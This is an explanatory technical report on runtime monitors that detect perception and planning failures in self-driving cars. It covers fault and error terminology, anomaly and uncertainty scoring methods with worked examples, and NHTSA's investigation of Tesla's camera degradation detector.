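# Runtime failure detection in autonomous vehicles and its transfer to language-model systems

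## What a runtime monitor does in a self-driving vehicle

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system during operation and signals when the system's output is probably unsafe or wrong. In a self-driving vehicle, it runs alongside the driving software many times a second while the vehicle is moving. The monitor usually only raises an alarm, and a backup program or a person behind the wheel acts on it.

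A runtime monitor can be very simple for some machines. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile factory robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. A car in a city needs more than this check, because a simple laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and the car would hardly move if it stopped for every object. It therefore relies on neural networks to identify what is around it. Those networks are sometimes wrong, so much of the monitor's work is estimating how reliable their output is at each moment.

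### One sensor frame, from camera to brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb at night, thirty metres ahead of the car. The car's cameras record an image, its lidar measures the distance to surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses, and its radar measures distance and speed using radio waves. A set of these readings taken at about the same instant is called a sensor frame.

Four stages then process the frame in turn, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes them in their classical form. Perception detects and classifies objects, marks the area where the car can drive, and estimates the position and velocity of moving objects. For this frame, its output might be "pedestrian, 30 metres, crossing from the right at walking pace". Prediction forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. Planning computes a path and a speed for the car, in this case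 bringing it to a stop. Control converts the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. By then the next frame has arrived, and the four stages repeat.

There are four places along this route where a monitor can read:

- The input: the camera image or lidar scan itself. A monitor here looks for darkness, blur, dirt or scenes unlike the training data. Tesla's degradation detection, which checks whether the cameras can still see well enough, belongs here.
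- The internal signals: the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute on the way from input to output.
- The output: the detected objects, the confidence attached to each, and whether they make sense together.
- The planned path: where the car is about to go. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists monitors that check a planner's path against the predicted motion of other road users and hand control to a fallback controller.

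A monitor on the car's input can raise an alarm early, but the problem it detects, such as a smeared lens, may not matter on an empty road. A monitor on the planned path checks something much closer to the harm, but if it relies on the car's own list of objects, it will miss a pedestrian that perception left off the list.

### Modular systems and end-to-end planners

The pipeline above is modular, with separate components and readable results between them. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian appeared in the perception output. However, errors in one component propagate to later ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, a small perception error that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

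An end-to-end planner is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path. In its purest form, it produces no readable intermediate outputs, which makes it difficult to find where an error began, as *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. Without those outputs, a monitor also has less information to check.

Few planners are that pure, though. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), many influential end-to-end designs keep structured intermediate results, such as a map of the scene from above or a set of detected objects. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) built monitors for one such research planner, VAD. Inside the network, the monitors could read image features, features of the bird's-eye view, and a planning representation of 512 numbers.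 Outside it, they could read the current driving command, nine numbers describing the car's own state, and the planned path as six future points. So all four reading places exist in VAD, but most of the internal numbers have no assigned meaning, and a monitor has to learn from data which of them are associated with failure.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues publicly that pure end-to-end systems risk failures nobody can explain, and Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard safety system that monitors every path its driving software proposes. Its vice president of onboard software made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), after the company had passed 200 million driverless miles. These statements call for some caution because Waymo is talking about its rivals. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar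 than people think* finds that the two companies' designs resemble each other more than the public argument suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system, in which one part of a large model fuses the sensor data and outputs both recognisable objects and learned features without names. For someone building a monitor, whether a system is called end-to-end matters less than which intermediate results it produces and whether they have a known meaning.

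### A missed pedestrian: fault, error and hazard

In 2025 the American Automobile Association tested automatic emergency braking with an adult-sized dummy that crossed the road in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The cars covered in its report, *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), included a 2024 Honda Accord. The Accord braked in time in all five daytime runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. In all five night runs with the same clothing, it gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed. A dealer had calibrated the sensors beforehand, and the car showed no sign of malfunction.

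ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises the definitions. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour. If a stone had cracked the camera lens and made the car miss the dummy, the cause would have been a hardware fault. Nothing suggests one here, since the same car had passed in daylight.

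The night runs suggest a model error, in which perception produced "no pedestrian" when there was one. AAA tested from outside, so the software may instead have detected the dummy and then discarded it, but an output was wrong in either case. The hazard is one level up, in the vehicle's behavior, and is the potential for a collision when the car fails to brake. The same error would have harmed nobody if the dummy had been standing well off the road on an empty stretch of test track.

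Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out the steps from error to harm and stress that time matters. One missed detection in one frame is usually harmless, because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. A detection that stays missing can leave too little distance to stop. The Accord's daytime results give a rough idea of how long is too long. It began braking 11.1 to 11.7 metres from the dummy, about a second before it would have hit it, and stopped with at least 2.4 metres to spare. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 metres a second, so if perception ran at ten frames a second, one late frame would delay braking by 1.1 metres and the car would still stop in time. Ten late frames in a row would use up the entire braking distance. A monitor that raises an alarm at every single-frame miss will therefore raise many alarms about harmless errors.

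Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that the later stages, prediction and planning, have no ground truth, unlike perception. Perception can be checked against whether a pedestrian was there. A prediction counts as an error when it leaves out a likely future, such as the car ahead turning, and a plan can only be judged better or worse relative to some policy.

Different fields define "fault" and "error" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts definitions from a software engineering standard in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which is nearly the reverse of the automotive order. The rest of this report uses the automotive order.

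### When every part works as built

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers cases like the Accord's night runs, in which every part works as built and the car still hits the dummy. ISO 26262 deals with departures from a design that is assumed to be safe, and ISO 21448 drops that assumption. Its central term is the functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind has an effect only when a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the scene, activates it. For the Accord, the triggering condition seems to be darkness combined with reflective clothing.

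Possenti and colleagues use the same boundary to classify sensor problems. Hardware damage, miscalibration and software defects are faults in the strict ISO 26262 sense. Rain, fog and glare fall under ISO 21448, and real incidents often involve both kinds of problem. Even a thorough hardware self-test can therefore keep passing until the collision. To catch such failures, a monitor has to evaluate the content of the data and the network's interpretation of it.

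Current sensors can detect the dummy, since a Toyota Camry avoided it in every night run of the same AAA tests, whatever it wore. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported a similar split among three 2023 models in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, while a Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one run of the whole study. The institute could not explain why the Honda and the Mazda performed poorly.

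### Three causes of model error

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) distinguishes three reasons a network gets a frame wrong.

Neural networks make mistakes even when the input resembles their training data. Ferreira and colleagues call these generalization errors, and noted in 2024 that the leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, labeled about 91% of photographs correctly.

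Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike the data a model learned from, and networks tend to be confidently wrong about them. Some contain a new kind of object, such as a dog when the network has no category for dogs. Others show familiar things in unfamiliar form, such as a known street in fog, an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures all came from summer.

In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input to fool the network. An attacker might paint black lines on the road so that the car mistakes them for lane markings.

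Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged on whether it catches wrong outputs, because many unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are not. A good deal of research has instead treated "unusual" as a stand-in for "wrong". Whether a reflective jacket at night was out of distribution for the Accord depends on Honda's training data, but hitting the dummy was a failure either way.

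Schotschneider and colleagues then map types of monitor to these causes, using one to three check marks:

| What the monitor reads | Ordinary mistakes | Out-of-distribution inputs | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Internal signals | ✓✓ | ✓✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Outputs | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |

Internal signals get the best marks in every column. The marks are based on a review of sixteen published methods and are not detection rates. Researchers tested more than half of these methods at least partly on image classification, often using small pictures of handwritten digits or single objects, which is very different from detecting a pedestrian at night. The marks probably reflect where researchers have worked more than what would succeed on a road. The planned path does not appear because the survey covers only perception.

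The survey's text is more cautious than its table. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but have trouble with subtle ones. Internal monitors can reveal more about the cause of a failure but often need a lot of computing power. Output monitors are simple, but they are less reliable because the network often assigns high confidence to wrong outputs. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks.

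### Why testing before release does not settle it

Testing finds many of these problems so that manufacturers can fix the network, and night-time braking has improved. The four models AAA tested avoided a dummy in ordinary clothes in 60% of night runs, compared with none in 2019. But the number of conditions to test grows quickly. The IIHS researchers tried four outfits at three levels of street lighting, or twelve combinations, all on low beams and at one speed. Testing each combination at five speeds and in five kinds of weather would bring the total to three hundred, even if the pedestrian always walked the same way.

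A tester also cannot safely infer how a car will behave in conditions between those tested. With the dummy in white clothing, the CR-V cut its speed by 95% on average under 10 lux of added street light (lux is a unit of illumination), but by only 62% under the brighter 20 lux. Ferreira and colleagues give the general reasons: engineers do not write down a learned model's behaviour as a specification, its reasoning is hard to trace, and the space of possible images is far too large to cover.

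A car can also leave the conditions it was tested for. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work, and ISO counts the state of the vehicle's own sensing as part of it. A sudden downpour can push a car out of that domain mid-trip. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety requirements should include an acceptable response to leaving the domain. Engineers can rehearse that response before release, but a runtime monitor in the vehicle has to detect when it is needed.

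A runtime monitor does not replace testing, as Schotschneider and colleagues state explicitly. A learned monitor is trained on collected data, so it has its own blind spots and also needs testing.

### Who takes over

An alarm's usefulness depends on who can act on it. ISO 21448 uses the standard scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2 (driver assistance), the system steers, controls speed, or does both. The driver watches the road and is the fallback, taking over when the system cannot continue. At Level 3, the system watches the road, and a person must be ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must provide its own fallback.

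In driver assistance, the driver may see a pedestrian the system has missed and brake, with or without an alarm. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, and ISO works through the case of a driver who falls asleep while a highway assistant steers. In a driverless car, nobody is there to correct an error that the monitor misses. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, describes how the response to an alarm also depends on the level of automation. At Level 3 the alarm can trigger a handover to the human, and at Level 4 it can trigger a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state that a vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip.

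Unnecessary alarms can also be dangerous. One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane for no reason creates a new hazard.

### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Most monitors score each frame and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A failure that triggers no alarm is called a miss, and an alarm raised when nothing has failed is a false alarm.

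In an example with eight frames, perception fails in three, which the monitor scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Perception works in the other five, which score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches two failures, misses the one at 0.3, and raises one false alarm, at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.25, it catches all three failures but raises two false alarms, at 0.7 and 0.4.

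AUROC describes the scores without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random non-failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three failures and five non-failures here form 15 pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all five non-failures, the one at 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than three. That makes 12 of 15, an AUROC of 0.80. The monitors that Advani and colleagues tested on two driving tasks had AUROCs from 0.636 to 0.924.

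A monitor can have a good AUROC and still be unusable, because AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are. At the first threshold in the example, the monitor raises a false alarm on one in five good frames. In a car that processes ten frames a second and almost never fails, that would be two false alarms every second.

### The order of the work

The first decision is the failure endpoint, the measurable event that counts as a failure. This choice can greatly change the measured failure rate. Advani and colleagues also monitored LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around the car, and counted a frame as failed when the drawn lanes were, on average, more than half a metre from the true ones. When they raised the limit from 0.3 to 0.75 metres, the share of failed frames fell from 80% to 14%, with the same network on the same roads.

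After fixing the endpoint, the builder chooses signals that are available while the car drives and that predict the endpoint. The builder then sets a threshold, which trades misses against false alarms, and chooses a response based on who the fallback is and how many seconds remain. The last step is to learn from vehicles in use. ISO 21448 devotes a clause to the period after release, when vehicles meet triggering conditions that nobody had listed. Some of these will cause failures that the original endpoint did not count, and the builder then has to change the endpoint.

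## Detecting degraded sensors and unfamiliar inputs

Monitors can check sensor data in two ways. A sensor-health check looks for a known problem, such as a blocked lens or fog. An anomaly monitor scores how unusual an image is compared with images from normal driving, without using a list of known problems.

### Missing frames, dirty lenses, glare and fog

The simplest health checks need no neural network. A camera running at ten frames a second should deliver one every 100 milliseconds, so a timer can raise an alarm when a frame is late. Two identical successive frames also suggest a fault, because electronic noise makes each new image slightly different even when the car is parked.

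Dirt on the lens is harder to detect because the camera still delivers frames on time. The car-parts supplier Valeo released WoodScape, a public dataset of images from obstructed cameras. Early detectors divided each image into tiles and gave every tile a soiling level. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares this approach with one that labels every pixel. Both show where the dirt is as well as how much there is, which is useful because a smear across the lane ahead matters far more than the same smear across the sky. The labels are a weak point because two people may assign the same smear to different levels.

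Researchers also make dirty images artificially. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds dirt, water blur, soiling patterns and scratches to a well-known set of driving recordings. For dirt, the software splits each image into a 10 × 10 grid, places random patches in every cell, and makes the patches stronger where the image is bright, because real dirt is more visible there.

Glare and fog damage an image in different ways. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulates both with short formulas, in which I is a pixel's original brightness from 0 to 255:

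- Glare: new value = I + α · 255 · exp(−r² / 2R²), cut off at 255. Here r is the pixel's distance from the centre of the glare, R is a radius of 150 to 300 pixels, and α is between 1.0 and 1.5.
- Fog: new value = (1 − α) · I + α · 255 · M. Here M is a haze pattern between 0 and 1, and α is between 0.4 and 0.8.

At the centre of the glare, the formula adds at least 255, so every pixel there ends up at 255 whatever was behind it. No later processing of the frame can recover that part of the scene. Fog reduces contrast instead. If a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 and the road behind has 110, the difference is 50. With α at 0.8 and equal haze over both, the difference shrinks to 10, so the pedestrian is still in the data at a fifth of the original contrast.

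Real fog also hides distant objects first. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) models this with the standard formula t = exp(−βd), where t is the share of an object's contrast that remains, d is its distance and β is the density of the fog. If an object keeps half its contrast at one distance, it keeps a quarter at twice that distance.

*Hidden Hazards* also tests a detector that marks the parts of an image where content has been lost. Its score is the overlap between the marked and true regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The detector scored about 0.66 for fairly heavy fog, 0.46 for severe glare and 0.19 for moderate glare. These scores understate its performance somewhat, because simulated glare brightens nearly every pixel a little and the detector is designed to mark only real loss. Its median running time was 92 milliseconds per frame, almost all of the 100 milliseconds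 between frames at ten frames a second.

### How a classifier scores visibility

To build a visibility classifier, engineers collect images, label each one as clear or degraded, and train a network to output a single score between 0 and 1 that is high for degraded images.

Suppose a car drives into a fog bank and the score, read every half second, rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.7 and then 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 raises the alarm one second after the first reading, and a threshold of 0.8 raises it half a second later. So the threshold affects how early warnings come as well as how often.

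A single score for the whole image can also hide a local problem. In an image of 24 tiles, for example, the two tiles covering the road ahead might score 0.9 and the other 22 score 0.05. The average would be 0.12, which suggests a clean lens. A monitor that gives more weight to the tiles along the planned path would raise an alarm.

The larger limit is that a classifier learns only the conditions in its training images. If those images include no smoke, its score for smoke is unreliable. Anomaly monitors are meant to avoid this problem by learning from normal driving alone.

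### Reconstruction error and SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an early and influential anomaly monitor for driving. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because the list can't hold every detail, the autoencoder learns to keep what it needs to rebuild its training images. An autoencoder trained only on images of sunny roads therefore rebuilds similar images well but does badly on images of heavy rain.

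The monitor works in four steps:

1. It rebuilds the camera image and takes the difference from the original at every pixel. The reconstruction error is the average of the squared differences over all pixels and colour channels.
2. Before deployment, engineers compute this error for many normal frames and fit a gamma distribution to the results, which is a bell-like curve for positive numbers with a longer tail on the right.
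3. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate for normal driving and read the threshold off the curve.
4. In the car, the monitor averages the error over several recent frames and raises an alarm when the average passes the threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, since 1% of the curve lies above that value. The averaging in step 4 filters out single odd frames. If four frames have the normal error of 0.038 and a fifth jumps to 0.12, their average is 0.054, which is below the threshold and doesn't trigger an alarm.

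Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle on three driving networks in 72 simulator runs of two laps each. They trained the networks in good conditions and then added darkness, rain, snow and fog, alone and in combination. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure, and an alarm as a hit only if it came at least about four seconds before the failure. In their main result, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

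With one driving network, one type of autoencoder and a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor caught 149 failures in unusual conditions and missed 47. It also raised 304 false alarms, so about two out of three alarms were wrong. A stricter threshold, set for 1%, cut the false alarms to 183 but also cut the failures caught to 107. At the 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate was 13.4% in unusual conditions and 4.2% in normal ones. The monitor is needed in conditions such as rain, but a threshold set on sunny days does not keep false alarms at the intended rate there.

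Researchers continued to use SelfOracle as a point of comparison. *MarMot* (2023), which presents a different runtime monitor, explains that a high reconstruction error in SelfOracle means that an image may lie outside the training data, and that the driving network may therefore be unreliable.

### Density and distance scores

Comparing pixels is a crude way to measure how unusual a scene is. A newer approach first passes the image through a feature extractor, a network that turns it into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers describing its content. The monitor then measures how far this list is from the lists for normal images.

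The Mahalanobis distance is a standard way to do this. With f for the new image's features, μ for the average features of the normal images and Σ for their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together, the formula is:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

A small case with two features shows why the covariance matters. Say the features are brightness and contrast, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that they usually rise together (a correlation of 0.8), because sunny scenes are bright and crisp while overcast ones are dim and flat. Two new frames arrive:

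- Frame A is 0.15 above average in both brightness and contrast. Its D² is 2.5.
- Frame B is 0.15 above average in brightness and 0.15 below average in contrast. Its D² is 22.5.

Both frames are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but B is bright and flat, like fog in sunshine, a combination that normal driving rarely produces. If the normal data follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal frames have a D² above 9.2, so a threshold there would pass A and flag B.

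The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal images form a single cloud around their average. Images from real driving form several clouds, such as one for highways and another for narrow streets. A Gaussian mixture model can fit several clouds. A normalizing flow is a network that learns to reshape complicated data into one simple cloud, so it can fit more irregular shapes. Both give a density, which is high where normal images are common and low where they are rare.

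Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, compared these methods using feature extractors that other groups had trained on very large image collections. For most tests, normal meant Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary city driving. They set each threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, and then counted the unusual images that also passed. The best combination overall was a normalizing flow on features from a model called Grounding DINO, and one version of it missed these shares:

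| Unusual condition | Share of images missed |
|---|---|
| Thick simulated fog | 0% |
| Thin simulated fog | 36% |
| Simulated lens flare | 5% |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 0% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real night | 2% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |

The two rain results suggest that simulated tests can be a poor guide to real conditions. The simulated images have visible drops on the lens, while the real ones mostly show wet streets and grey skies, and the monitor missed a third of the real images. The choice of features also matters a great deal. The same kind of flow missed 88% of the thin-fog images when it used features from a version of DINOv2, another extractor.

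All these figures come with false alarms on 5% of normal images, which is far too many for a car in service. They also measure detection of unusual images rather than errors in the car's perception.

### Unusual does not mean wrong

Keser and colleagues also tested their monitor on images of Indian roads, and it flagged every one. This is a perfect result for detecting unfamiliar scenes, but the monitor would be useless for safety on those roads because an alarm on every frame doesn't show which frames are dangerous.

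A further experiment of theirs measured the link with errors directly. They took networks trained on Cityscapes that label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on, and ran them on the Indian images. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. One of the networks scored 43.6 out of 100 on all the images. The researchers then removed the images that the monitor rated most unusual:

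| Images kept | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 |

In these results, how unusual an image is only weakly predicts whether the network will make errors. The score rises at each step, so the monitor does find risky inputs on average, and Keser and colleagues read the results that way. But discarding three quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points, and the network still did badly on the most familiar quarter. SelfOracle's 304 false alarms fit the same pattern, because the weather was unusual in those cases but the car stayed on the road.

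The opposite case, in which the network gives a wrong output for a familiar image, is worse for this type of monitor because nothing triggers it. According to Schotschneider and colleagues, this usually happens because the network is too small for the task, the training data has too little variety, or the network has learned irrelevant patterns. For example, a network might have learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the painted crossing under their feet. It could then miss someone crossing between two junctions on a sunny day, even though the road, the light and the person are all ordinary.

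Small objects cause another kind of miss. Suppose an unfamiliar object, such as a child lying in the road, covers 40 pixels of a 200-by-66-pixel image, the size SelfOracle's driving networks used. Even if the autoencoder reconstructs those pixels as badly as possible, the average error over the whole image rises by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than the variation of about 0.01 among normal frames in the gamma example above.

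The next section covers researchers' attempts to track actual errors more closely by computing the same density scores on the driving network's internal features. Input monitors are still useful for problems that affect the whole image, such as fog, glare and a blocked lens. Even these problems have proved difficult to detect on the road, and the best-documented case involves several million cars.

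### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, with the driver as the fallback. When Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view has become too poor. Tesla sent this system to new and existing cars as a software update.

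On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. The agency wanted to know whether FSD could detect and respond to such conditions, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed.

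By 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars and is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one.

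Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. By that estimate, the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The true number of crashes could be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period. A company that does not label crashes by visibility cannot count how often its detector missed poor visibility before a crash. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

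Glare that hides a stopped car from the perception network also affects the images used by a camera-based detector, so one condition can disable both components. This is called a common-cause failure. The detector can still work, because recognising a washed-out image is easier than finding a car in it. Radar could have provided an independent check, but Tesla had removed it.

### The evidence NHTSA requested

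In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is close to a checklist of what anyone should know about a visibility detector before trusting it. It names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for both it covers:

- Training data: the size of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples in each show fog, glare or airborne dust. NHTSA also wants ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the detector.
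- Hits and misses: the number of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences.
- Thresholds: the cut-off for an alarm, and the date and reason for any change to it.

The first two items need to be read together. If only 1% of the test images showed dust, a detector could miss every one of them and still be right 99% of the time.

NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, including whether missed detections rose or fell after each change. A higher detection threshold makes the ride smoother, but any additional misses may not become apparent until a car drives into a dust cloud.

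The agency also wants the warning time split into three delays: from when an obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it, from first detection to the driver alert, and from the alert to FSD switching off. Suppose a dust cloud comes into view four seconds before the car reaches it. If recognition takes two and a half seconds and the alert takes another second, the driver has half a second left. A test that scores images one at a time would record this as a success because it doesn't measure the delays.

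An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any studies of the effect on safety. It has also asked which conditions the detector cannot recognise at all, and how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear weather.

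One request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had already handed over. NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that removing radar made the cars safer. In messages that appear in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he wrote that "radar actually reduces signal/noise" now that vision had become so good. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, a frequent critic of Tesla's driver-assistance claims, disputes that last point. Musk's position has a real engineering basis, since a noisy second sensor can cause false braking,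 but it does not explain why the camera-based detector gave so little warning.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a method, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the degradation glare causes. The agency has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. Even if the method works as Tesla described, it addresses glare, but some of the crashes under investigation happened in fog or dust.

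Outsiders cannot review most of Tesla's detailed defence. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) argues that publishing its first answers would help competitors improve their technology and let hostile parties smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records a later answer that Tesla wanted to keep entirely confidential, so no public version exists. In December 2025, Tesla also requested confidentiality for data on 22 crash reports.

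Tesla's answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on alert thresholds, false-alarm changes, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us". The requests on recognition delays and training data were still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

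## Predicting errors from a model's internal signals and outputs

A visibility detector checks the image before the driving network processes it. A monitor can also use what the network computes from the image, which should make its warnings match the network's actual errors more closely. Researchers have tried this in three main ways: measuring the network's uncertainty, measuring how unusual its internal activations are, and training a second network on the first one's past errors.

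### Uncertainty scores

The cheapest score uses probabilities that many networks already output. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of class i. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and signpost. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm only in the second case. It would miss an error if the network assigned a probability of 0.98 to the wrong class.

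Entropy is also an unreliable sign of error in planners, which assign probabilities to candidate paths, because more than one path can be safe. A planner might give 0.5 to passing a parked van and 0.5 to waiting behind it. This gives the highest possible entropy for two options, even though both may be safe.

Dropout gives a score for networks that output a single number, such as a steering angle. During training, it switches off a few randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't come to rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but a monitor can leave it on, pass the same image through the network many times, and measure how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble instead compares the outputs of several complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

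Suppose the five networks in an ensemble predict steering angles of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 degrees for a familiar bend, a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees. On a snow-covered road, the same networks predict 4, −2, 9, 1 and 6 degrees, and the standard deviation rises to 3.8 degrees.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared both methods with SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor. The test set contained 265 simulated failures in which a car steered by a small lane-keeping network left the road. Some happened in bad weather, and others in sunshine with deliberately defective networks. The results below are averages for warnings given one to three seconds before a failure.

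| Monitor | Failures predicted | Alarms that were right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

The gap was widest for the defective networks, where the ensemble of five predicted 92% of failures and SelfOracle predicted 57%. SelfOracle's lower figure makes sense because the sunny images looked normal.

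These figures are somewhat inflated. Grewal and colleagues reported each method at the threshold that gave its best results in the same tests. They also retrained the networks they used for scoring but took the failures from older recordings, so the scores probably come from different networks than the ones that drove off the road.

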